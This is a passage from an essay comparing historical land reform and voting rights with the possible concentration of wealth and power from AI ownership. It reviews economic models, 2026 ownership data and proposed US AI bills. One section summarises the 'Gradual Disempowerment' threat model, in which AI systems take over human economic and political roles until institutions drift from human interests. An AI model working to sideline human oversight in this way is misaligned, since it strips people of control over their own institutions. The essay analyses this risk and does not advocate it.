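
### Cotton machines and voting rights

For decades after 1900, Southern planters also helped shape national policy. Few Southerners could vote and one party dominated elections, so Southern Democrats served long terms in Congress and rose to chair many committees. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), explain what the planters wanted from these legislators.

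A cotton farm needed a few workers for most of the year and many more to weed in summer and pick in autumn. If a worker left in September, the planter could lose part of his crop. Planters could keep workers by raising wages, but they found it cheaper to offer help that workers couldn't get elsewhere, such as credit, a doctor's visit, a house in old age, or a word with the sheriff when a son was in jail. Alston and Ferrie call this arrangement paternalism. It worked because Black Southerners had no vote, little protection from violence and no public welfare. If the government had provided pensions or fair courts, the planter's favours would have lost much of their value.

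Southern members of Congress resisted federal welfare or limited its reach. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, who made up most of the Black workforce in the South. The minimum wage law of 1938 left out farm workers too.

In 1950 workers picked about nine-tenths of American cotton by hand, but by the late 1960s machines harvested nearly all of it. Weedkillers removed much of the summer work. Planters no longer needed a large, settled workforce, and Alston and Ferrie argue that this is why Southern committee chairs stopped blocking welfare programmes in the 1960s. Some landowners now preferred that unneeded workers leave, and federal benefits, more generous in Northern cities, encouraged them to do so.

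The timing fits, but two facts count against the argument. Congress extended Social Security to regular farm workers in 1950 and to more of them in 1954, when most cotton was still picked by hand. Officials also had an administrative reason to leave farm workers out in 1935, because they doubted they could collect contributions from so many small employers.

Mechanisation may also have been partly a response to workers leaving for Northern cities. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu (2014) studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black families out of the flooded counties for good. Landowners there mechanised sooner than those in similar counties that stayed dry.

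The end of the planters' need for labour, whatever caused it, did not by itself restore Black southerners' vote. Most senators from the former Confederacy voted against the Voting Rights Act in 1965, though cotton was already largely mechanised. The act passed because the civil rights movement had persuaded the rest of the country. It suspended literacy tests, sent federal examiners to register voters and required much of the South to get federal approval for any change in voting rules. In Mississippi the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967.

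Mechanisation may have made Southern leaders less determined to resist civil rights, but it also put farm workers out of work. Many Black families in the cotton counties gained the vote just as landowners stopped needing their labour, and many others had already left.

The new protections have since weakened. In 2013 the Supreme Court ended the requirement for federal approval. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court struck down Louisiana's congressional map as an illegal racial gerrymander, and a month later the state passed a new map that removed a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). The historian Gregory Downs has compared these rulings to the end of Reconstruction (Russell, *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*, 2026). An election law expert thinks that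 the November midterm results softened the immediate effect but not the long-term one (Schoenherr, *WashU Expert*, 2026). Planters have nothing to do with this dispute, and Black Southerners still vote in large numbers, but it shows that their representation still depends partly on national institutions that can reverse their decisions.

### Haiti after 1804

Haiti's revolution went much further than Reconstruction. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue was the world's largest sugar producer, and about nine-tenths of its people were enslaved. The enslaved people revolted that August, won their freedom, and defeated the army that Napoleon sent to restore French control. Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared independence in January 1804. He had most of the remaining French colonists killed and made their estates state property. The constitution of 1805 abolished slavery forever and barred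 nearly all white people from owning land.

The old owners never came back, but the new rulers wanted plantations too. They expected another French invasion and needed to export sugar and coffee to pay for an army. Dessalines used soldiers to keep people at work on the estates. After his assassination in 1806, the country split. Henri Christophe kept the plantation system going in the north, where he made himself king. Alexandre Pétion, president in the south, began dividing estates among his soldiers, giving more land to those of higher rank.

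Ordinary Haitians preferred to grow food on their own plots, and they mostly succeeded. The country had plenty of unused land in the hills and no force that could bring back people who settled there. In 1826 President Jean-Pierre Boyer issued a Rural Code that tied labourers to estates, but it largely failed. This left landlords with little to live on, as Domar's argument would predict.

Small farms have dominated Haiti ever since, making this one of the most lasting transfers of land in modern history, but it did not lead to broad political representation. The constitution of 1816 made the presidency a lifetime office. Later presidents were mostly generals, and for the rest of the century they usually gained and lost office by force.

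The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Haiti: State Against Nation* (1990) that the elite turned to trade once it could no longer live off estates. Peasants grew coffee, merchants in the ports exported it, and the government taxed it at the docks. Whoever held the capital city and the customs houses had an income that did not depend on the peasants' consent. The peasants owned their land but had almost no influence over how the state spent their taxes.

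Other countries also made things worse. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs in return for recognising Haiti's independence, partly to compensate the former planters. Haiti borrowed to pay, and the related debts lasted until 1947. The United States withheld recognition until 1862. Haiti's history shows that breaking up the estates was not enough to secure representation, but it doesn't prove that small farms do nothing for it, because a richer and safer Haiti might have had different politics.

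### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan carried out some of the most thorough land reforms of the twentieth century without a revolution. All three acted within a few years of Japan's defeat in 1945.

In Japan, tenants farmed about 46 percent of the land and often paid half their crop in rent. Landlords had many allies in the Japanese parliament, which produced a mild reform bill in late 1945. The American occupation authorities rejected it as too weak, and a much stronger law passed in October 1946. The government bought all the land of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out, leaving each resident landlord about one hectare of rented land in most of the country. It then sold the land it had bought to the tenants. The government paid 1945 prices despite soaring inflation, so landlords received almost nothing in real terms. By 1950 tenants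 farmed only about a tenth of the land.

Japan has been a democracy since then, but land reform is not the only reason. Men had been able to vote since 1925, and the occupation that imposed the reform also gave women the vote, which they first used in April 1946, six months before the land law. The new owners became a powerful group of voters. Rural districts had more seats than their population justified, and farmers used them to keep the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in office for most of the next half-century, in return for high rice prices.

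Taiwan's land reform was carried out by a dictatorship, the Nationalist government that had fled to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. Its leaders owned little land there, so they lost almost nothing in the reform, and it weakened local families who might have opposed them. They also believed that unhappy tenants had helped the Communists win on the mainland. They capped rents in 1949, and in 1953 they made landlords sell anything above about three hectares of average rice land in return for bonds and shares in state companies. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987, and voters first elected the whole legislature in 1992.

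South Korea falls between these two. Tenants farmed about two-thirds of its land in 1945. The American military government sold land that Japanese owners had held, and in 1950 the new South Korean government limited farms to three hectares. North Korea had already given land to its peasants, which put pressure on the South to do the same. Wartime inflation destroyed most of the value of the bonds that landlords received as compensation. By the early 1950s tenants farmed less than a tenth of the land. All adults could vote from 1948, but authoritarian presidents and generals ruled for most of the period until 1987.

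The landlords in these countries were unusually weak. Many Korean and Taiwanese landowners had cooperated with Japanese rule, and the reformers had armies and owed the landlords nothing. Caps on farm size then stopped anyone from buying the land back, and fast-growing industry gave ambitious families better investments.

Land reform may have prepared the way for democracy by removing the class most likely to resist it, as Ansell and Samuels's theory would suggest, but more than thirty years passed in Taiwan and South Korea between land reform and free national elections, and both became industrial societies in the meantime. By 1987 a few family-run conglomerates owned a large part of Korean industry. This concentration didn't prevent the transition to democracy, although it gave those families a great deal of influence afterwards.

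### Italy in 1950 and Peru in 1969

Italy is a rarer case of a working democracy dividing up estates. Landless labourers in the south had been occupying uncultivated land, and in October 1949 police killed three of them at Melissa in Calabria. The Communist Party was gaining support in the countryside. In 1950 the governing Christian Democrats passed laws to expropriate parts of the large estates in selected areas, compensating the owners with government bonds. State agencies distributed about 700,000 hectares.

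Bruno Caprettini, Lorenzo Casaburi and Miriam Venturini compared towns just inside the reform areas with towns just outside, before and after 1950. The Christian Democrats gained votes inside the boundary, largely from the Communists. The party kept that advantage for about four decades, until it collapsed in corruption scandals in the early 1990s.

Gratitude for a farm seems unlikely to last that long, especially as many families later gave up farming. The three researchers find signs of a continuing exchange, in which the party kept directing public jobs and other benefits to the reform areas and voters there kept supporting it. A party machine took over much of the landowners' hold over these voters. This was an improvement in that the ballot was secret and voters could leave the party without losing their land, but they still voted partly to keep a patron.

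Peru tried land reform under both a democracy and a dictatorship within five years. In 1964 Fernando Belaúnde, an elected president, got a weakened land law through a hostile Congress. It exempted the great sugar estates on the coast, and he redistributed little land under it. General Juan Velasco Alvarado overthrew him in October 1968. Velasco's government announced its own law in June 1969 and sent troops to occupy the sugar estates within days. Over the next decade the military took about 9 million hectares, paying mostly in bonds that inflation soon made worthless.

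Many of Velasco's officers had fought rural guerrillas in 1965 and blamed the landlords for the unrest. They also wanted to break a political class that had long obstructed the army. They did not want peasants to run things for themselves. Most of the land went to cooperatives under state managers, and a government agency organised the new members and tried to keep them out of rival unions.

The haciendas never returned, but the cooperatives did badly, and in the 1980s their members divided most of them into family plots. Since the 1990s, when the government lifted the limits on farm size, companies growing asparagus, grapes and other export crops have built up very large holdings on the coast. Political rights came separately, through a new constitution written by an assembly that Peruvians elected in 1978. It ended the literacy test for voting, and people who could not read voted for a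 president for the first time in 1980. The test had excluded much of the indigenous rural population, including many who had just received land.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What owners lost | Who enforced it | Political rights | How long the change held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US South, 1865 | Enslaved people, without payment, but not land | Federal army, in falling numbers until 1877 | Black men voted from 1867, and most lost the vote between 1890 and 1908 | Emancipation held. Black voting needed new federal enforcement from 1965 |
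| Haiti, 1804 | Slaves and land, and often their lives | The former slaves' own army | Rule by presidents for life and generals | Small farms still dominate |
| Japan, 1946 | Most rented land, for almost nothing | American occupation and Japanese officials | Full adult suffrage from 1946 | Both still hold |
| Taiwan, 1953 | Land above about 3 hectares, for bonds and shares | Nationalist dictatorship | Martial law until 1987 | Small ownership held, and democracy came about 40 years later |
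| South Korea, 1950 | Land above 3 hectares, for bonds that lost their value | New Korean state with American backing | Vote from 1948, but mostly authoritarian rule until 1987 | Small ownership held |
| Italy, 1950 | Parts of large estates in selected areas, for bonds | Agencies of an elected government | Free elections throughout | The governing party's gains lasted about 40 years |
| Peru, 1969 | Nearly all haciendas, for bonds that lost their value | Military government | No national vote until 1978, and no literacy test from 1980 | Haciendas gone, but new large farms since the 1990s |

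Landowners' loss of their land usually lasted longer than the political rights given to the people who worked it. The two changes seldom came together, and Japan was the only place where both happened quickly and lasted. In the American South, freed people got the vote but no land, and the landowners eventually helped to take the vote away.

The land reforms that lasted are the best known, which makes land reform look more durable than it was. Guatemala's elected government gave land to about 100,000 families between 1952 and 1954. After a coup with American support, the new government returned most of it to the former owners. In Chile, elected governments broke up most of the large estates between 1967 and 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet's regime later gave back roughly a third of the land they had taken.

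### Why dictators redistributed more land

Dictatorships carried out most of the land redistribution that the political scientist Michael Albertus documented in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015). He gathered yearly records of how much land governments took from large owners and gave to others, with the most detail for Latin America between 1930 and 2008. For land, this conflicts with the revolt theory of the franchise, which assumes that poor voters will use a majority to take from the rich.

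His explanation is that a ruler must both want land reform and be able to carry it out. Rulers usually want it when they belong to a different group from the landowners and see them as rivals, as Velasco's officers and the Nationalists in Taiwan did. Carrying it out is easier in a dictatorship. In a democracy, a land law has to get through a legislature, survive the courts and rely on local officials. Landowners can stop it by winning at any one of these points, and they can afford good lawyers. Congress, for example, removed the most valuable estates from Belaúnde's law before passing it.

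Many dictators left the estates alone, and rulers who depended on landowners, as Pinochet partly did, tended to protect their estates. So dictatorship by itself doesn't predict redistribution. The period also matters, because demand for land was strongest in the mid-twentieth century, when much of Latin America was under military rule. By the time democracy spread in the 1980s, fewer people lived off farming. Albertus allows for differences between periods, but they are hard to separate completely from the type of government.

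In a later book, *Property without Rights* (2021), Albertus shows that dictators who handed out land often withheld full legal title to it. Farmers without title can't sell their plots or borrow against them, so they depend on the government for credit and seed, and officials can threaten to take the land back. Mexico distributed about half its farmland this way after its 1910 revolution, mostly to village communities called ejidos. Their members could not legally sell or rent their plots until 1992, and for most of that time they were among the most reliable voters for the ruling party, which held the presidency from 1929 to 2000.

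## Models and data on the ownership of AI

Landowners in the historical cases needed people to work the land, but the writers most worried about AI start from the possibility that its owners would need hardly anyone. No economy yet runs mainly on AI, so their arguments are forecasts, though some are detailed enough to check step by step.

### Carvalho's three steps

Carvalho describes three steps by which AI could break democratic institutions, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Only the first step requires a few companies to control AI.

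In the first step, he expects Washington to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them and favour a few of them, because AI matters for defence and economic growth and the United States fears falling behind China. Companies with that backing could borrow cheaply and buy up their suppliers and customers. They could also raise prices until they took most of their customers' gains from AI, because a firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its work around one AI system can't easily go back.

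AI companies could turn this market power into political power by lobbying. They would also have a strong position in tax negotiations, because as people lost their jobs, income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed benefits, and the government would have to turn to the companies for money. The companies could put pressure on a firm or a whole country by cutting it off from systems it could no longer do without, much as workers have traditionally put pressure on owners by withdrawing their labour.

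In the second step, the mutual dependence between owners and workers ends. Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants, and was tied to them by custom. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and buys what it needs with the profit. With good enough robots, the family could use the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its house, leaving the state few wages or sales to tax. Rich families would then have no material reason to support public schools, health care or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

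In the third step, unrest becomes less of a threat, which weakens the main reason the rich share power in Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt theory. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases helped to suppress it. This is one of the few parts of his argument with direct evidence, though the evidence comes from a country without competitive elections. He also expects personalised entertainment to distract people from politics, which is more speculative.

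The first step looks weaker if advanced AI turns out to be cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model with strong reasoning abilities. The company had reportedly trained an earlier model, V3, for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent. If small organisations could run the best AI on their own machines, nobody could threaten to cut off their access.

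Carvalho gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. The most capable systems may still need enormous computing power. Governments may restrict AI on security grounds, which would protect existing companies from competition. Profits might also move to companies that build products on top of AI models, as internet profits went more to Google and Facebook than to network equipment makers.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

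Drago and Laine (2025) develop the second step in *The Intelligence Curse*. They use the term for the loss of governments' and companies' incentive to invest in people when AI does the work. They take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then replace people level by level, up to the executives.

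Drago and Laine respond to the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. They argue that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. They also suggest watching for governments that come to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as some now rely on oil.

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can remove a government by voting or revolting. They expect AI to weaken the first reason directly. Like Carvalho, they also expect it to make revolt harder, because governments could spot nearly all serious threats and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. People could still vote, and votes can protect those who produce little, as they do retired people. Carvalho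 considers the welfare state unaffordable but thinks politicians can't dismantle it, citing, for example, the political damage they would suffer for ending Social Security, the American public pension.

Drago and Laine answer that countries compete, so a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let its companies reinvest the money. They accept that strong institutions can resist this pressure, and they think this probably requires democracy. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether voters can secure a share of the income from AI while their work is still needed. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because the taxes that support them come largely from people whose work the economy needs.

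Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without people, who influence them by working, buying, voting and refusing orders. If AI systems gradually took over these roles, each institution could drift away from what people want, even without a coup or an AI plotting against anyone. Drift in one would encourage drift in the others, for example if companies run mostly by AI lobbied for laws that suited them.

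Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the owners could lose control too. If so, spreading ownership more widely would solve only part of the problem. They support their argument with reasoning and examples, but have no data that would test it.

### Wages when AI can do all the essential work

These arguments assume that most people's work would lose its economic importance, and economists have tried to work out when that would happen. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI can do any job if it has enough of it. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to growth, while other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, is valuable but not essential. Restrepo concludes that AI would eventually do all kinds of essential work, alone or alongside people, while some of the other work might still be done only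 by people.

A firm won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is essential, output ends up as:

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. In this invented example, H is 100 and A is 1:

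| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages never fall in this example, but workers lose nearly all their leverage. A general strike would cut output by half in the first row and by only 1 percent in the last. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, whereas in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

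Total wages in his model are higher than they were before AI, because if they were lower, workers could form a separate economy without AI and produce as much as they used to. This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the separate economy has to compete with AI for it.

Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. But a few people may own most of the land, whereas everyone owns their own labour. After emancipation, freed people in Haiti could leave the estates for unused hills, but most of those in Barbados had no similar land to move to.

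Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has published a more pessimistic argument based on scarce resources. It treats AI as a huge addition to the supply of labour. When there are many more workers but no more factories, roads or railways, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall.

How far wages fall depends on what else grows. Suppose output equals technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.4, with exponents chosen for illustration. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started. But suppose production also uses land, the supply of land is fixed, and the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Wages then still fall by about a fifth when labour and capital both grow tenfold.

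Better technology could raise wages for many years, but the essay argues that technology must eventually approach physical limits. Wages used to have a floor because the population shrank when pay fell below the cost of food. AI systems need only energy and hardware, so competition with them could push pay below that floor. The essay offers a guess that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

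These are one person's guesses, and they concern only wages. The essay points out that people could live well on dividends, public benefits or charity. But public benefits depend on political decisions, so people who relied on them would need their votes to count even more than they do now.

The two arguments have the same conclusions about what happens once AI can do everything, except on how much land and other fixed resources matter. They are less informative about how long that will take. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of computing power makes the change gradual. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better software, each advance can automate a whole type of work at once, and pay in that occupation may drop suddenly. Neither argument includes a government or elections, so neither can show what workers would do politically while they still had leverage.

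### Who would receive the income from capital

If income shifts from work to capital, political equality depends more on who owns the capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless wars or heavy taxes intervene. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

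In the past, they say, capital and labour needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich built up capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which limited inequality from capital. Robots that can work without people stay useful however many there are, so the return on capital falls more slowly and nearly all income eventually goes to the robots' owners.

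The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms replace labour with capital when their relative costs change. Capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates only if the elasticity is above one. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that most estimates are well below one, and Trammell and Patel cite and accept the same kind of evidence. But these estimates come from machines that need people to run them, so they can't show what would happen with machines that don't.

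In the United States, the Gini coefficient of income before redistribution is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. Trammell and Patel calculate that full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets. They expect a figure nearer 0.95 because company shares would gain most, and shares are much more concentrated than wealth in general. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. The highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

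Inequality could keep growing from there, because richer people tend to save more and have access to better investments. Suppose one family earns 7 percent a year, another earns 5 percent, and both reinvest everything. After a century, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's will be more than six times what it was at the start. Today a poor but talented person can sometimes catch up by starting a company, but Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI does the entrepreneur's work. They see a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Such a tax would require many governments to act against their richest residents at the same time.

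A more formal model suggests the outcome is less certain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates households that differ in skill and wealth and can't fully insure themselves against losing income. Total household consumption falls when automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining difficult, wears out existing equipment and enriches only a few owners. It rises when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader.

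Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these cases. But he chose several of the important numbers himself and calls the pessimistic case a stress test. The two cases also differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much ownership alone matters.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could, such as a local water supply. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal and answering each question costs little, so the largest company can spread the training cost over the most users.

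*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares the cost of training with the size of the market. By its rough figures, a company might spend $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it, and earn more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several competitors. The paper also argues that the best new models learn mainly by practising on problems that engineers design, so having more users doesn't give a company the decisive data advantage that a social network has.

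They mainly argue that rivals can catch up cheaply. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. Because performance improves slowly as spending rises, a company with a much smaller budget can also build a model nearly as good. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 after a training run that cost about a twentieth as much, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind V3.

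Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which AI transforms the economy without making its developers especially rich. World output grows from $110 trillion to $672 trillion by 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition cuts their profit margins to about 1 percent, roughly what American grocery chains earn, so each makes $100 billion. Their combined profit of $400 billion is about 0.06 percent of world output. Goldstein and Salib offer this as one possibility among many, and the size of the profits depends heavily on the margin. At 30 percent, the same four companies would make $12 trillion, or nearly 2 percent of world output.

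The case against a natural monopoly is fairly convincing for the AI models that people can buy. Barnett (2026), a law article, also finds little basis for antitrust action against generative AI companies so far. But Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and accept that those markets look more concentrated. In Restrepo's model, most of the income would go to those markets. Competition among AI developers also lowers the price of having AI do a job, which lowers the most an employer would pay a person to do the same work.

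Comparisons between public models can also make the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A rival can match last year's public model and still be far behind what the leading companies use themselves.

### Ownership and control in late 2026

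Two official sources help show how far any of this has happened. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the share of business output that goes to workers, and the Federal Reserve estimates who holds the country's wealth.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US business output, excluding farms | 53.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Third quarter of 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
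| Shares held by the richest 1% of US households | About half | 2025 | Federal Reserve |
| Americans who own no shares | 42% | 2022 | Trammell |
| Gini coefficient of US share ownership | Above 0.9 | 2025 estimate | Trammell |
| US corporate capital in private companies | 19%, up from 8% in 2000 | 2025 | Trammell |
| Companies training the most capable models | Three, or four with xAI | Early 2026 | Goldstein and Salib |
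| Corporate taxes as a share of government revenue, average for OECD countries | 11.5% | 2022 | Drago and Laine |

The labour share has fallen from about 63 percent in 2000, in line with the forecasts, but this is poor evidence for them because most of the fall came before companies used modern AI. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Workers still receive more than half of business output, so a general strike would do enormous damage. Corporate taxes also provide a far smaller share of government revenue than oil does in Saudi Arabia, where it provides about three-quarters.

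AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion in March 2026, or about 0.02 percent of world output. Concentrated share ownership is much larger in scale and better documented, and it predates the AI boom. If AI shifts income towards shareholders, it will do so in a country where two-fifths of people own no shares.

Share ownership also doesn't determine who makes decisions. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described a structure that gives those shareholders almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors. A trust, whose members may not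 directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Millions of people could eventually own part of Anthropic through their pensions and have no say in what it does. The arrangement could protect the company from investors who want it to take more risks, but it relies on the judgement of very few people.

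Borrowing also separates money from control, because lenders help to pay for data centres in return for interest but get no votes. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If AI earns more than shareholders expect, they get most of the extra profit, but if it earns less, the losses could spread well beyond them and governments might come under pressure to rescue the companies.

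### Campaign money and new laws

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict regulation, reported raising $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Parts of the industry were therefore funding opposite sides of the debate over regulation, which looks more like the competition between rich groups that Ansell and Samuels describe than the single elite in Carvalho's account.

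The AI industry's spending on the November 2026 midterm elections achieved little. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so some industry-backed candidates may have lost for unrelated reasons.

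This is evidence against the claim that AI money already controls American elections, but it covers only one election and one kind of influence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's persistence theory, owners who lose political power respond by spending more. Election results also don't measure the influence companies can have on officials through lobbying, government contracts and advice on technical questions that few legislators understand.

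As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause others through unintended actions, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

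In Carvalho's scenario, governments remove rules that hinder AI companies, whereas these bills would add rules. Their main provisions concern dangerous models and do little about who owns the companies or receives the profits. The bills could even reduce competition, because a large company can pay for evaluators and lawyers and wait for approval more easily than a small one can. A law that restrained the leading companies might therefore also protect them from the cheaper rivals that Goldstein and Salib are counting on.

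## How far the historical cases apply to AI

No AI company has taken power away from a country's voters, so warnings that this could happen rely heavily on what earlier owners of capital did. Planters and landlords differed from today's AI companies in several politically important ways, some of which strengthen the historical warning and some of which weaken it.

### Owners who may not need workers

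Planters needed workers, which gave them a reason to deny workers the vote but also gave workers some leverage. If AI did most of the work, both that reason and that leverage would disappear.

Owners would still have another reason to fear voters, because voters could tax them. Owners stand to lose more in an election when wages are a smaller share of output. In Restrepo's example of an economy with an output of 1,000 and wages of 100, the government would have to take 44 percent of all other income to bring workers up to half of output. If wages already made up half of output, it would need no tax.

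Southern planters resisted welfare programmes less once machines picked their cotton, but that episode was short and is disputed. The Scottish Highlands are an older case of owners who no longer needed the people on their land. In the early nineteenth century, many landlords there found sheep more profitable than small tenants and evicted thousands of tenant families, who had no vote.

In 1884 Parliament gave the vote to many of the remaining small tenants, known as crofters, and the next year they elected several candidates of their own. In 1886 Parliament gave crofters secure tenure and a commission to set fair rents. The crofters had also withheld rent and occupied land, so the vote was not the only cause. Still, people whom the owners didn't need won back some of their large losses after they gained the vote.

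Planters needed workers, but owners of AI may not. This makes the warning stronger for people whose votes are insecure, but it also makes AI owners less likely to copy planters' methods such as vagrancy laws, which existed to keep workers in place.

### Countries where most adults can vote

Few slave or estate societies had broad representation to lose, so the clearest cases of its removal are the Southern states after 1890 and the Caribbean assemblies. In both, many of the people who lost the vote or their elected assembly had gained their political rights within living memory, and a national or imperial government allowed the removal. Owners who wanted to end elections in a modern democracy would have to take the vote from nearly everyone, including judges, soldiers and their own staff. The historical cases therefore give less reason to expect that established democracies will lose their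 elections, which fits Ansell and Samuels's finding that inequality has no consistent effect on how fair elections are.

Owners of capital can capture political institutions without taking away anyone's vote. Chilean landlords did so because they could see how their workers voted and could evict them. An AI company has no such power over most citizens today, but it could gain it by paying their incomes directly or by running the system that decides who qualifies for public benefits.

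Many countries also have no broad representation to lose. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The historical cases of blocked representation apply directly to these countries, where the question is whether AI would help rulers stay in power.

### Software that moves and data centres that don't

In Boix's theory, landowners resist democracy more strongly than people who can move their assets abroad. AI includes both kinds of asset. A company can copy a model to another country in hours, but a data centre is hard to move because it is a large building that needs permits and a lot of electricity.

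AI companies are more mobile than planters were, which should make them less hostile to elections but also harder to tax. Carvalho describes the usual method of avoiding tax, in which a company registers its intellectual property in a low-tax country and charges its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. If a subsidiary earns 100 units and pays 80 for the right to use a model, a 30 percent profit tax raises 6 units rather than 30. Countries may also undercut each other's tax rates. Taxing consumption instead would fall hardest on the poor, and it would raise little if most people have little to spend. The warning is therefore stronger for countries that buy their AI from abroad than for the United States, where the largest AI companies are based.

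Data centres give voters something fixed to act on. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites an American bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres. Nathan Sanders and a co-author write in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opposition to these buildings crosses party lines, but they worry that arguing about buildings distracts people from the companies' political and financial influence. A company that can't build in one state can often build in the next, much as planters could move enslaved people west.

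### A handful of firms

A planter competed with thousands of others and sold sugar or cotton at the world market price. He could protect his profit only by keeping his costs down, so he wanted laws that kept labour cheap. There are only a few leading AI companies, and they may be able to raise their prices.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's persistence theory, owners have a political advantage when there are few of them, because each gets back more of what he spends on influence. In the earlier example, one of 20 landowners got back 2.5 units for each unit he spent, while one of four companies would get back 12.5. This strengthens the warning, as long as the companies have large profits to defend. If competition cuts their profit margins to those of a grocer, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, they have much less to gain from political influence and less to spend on it.

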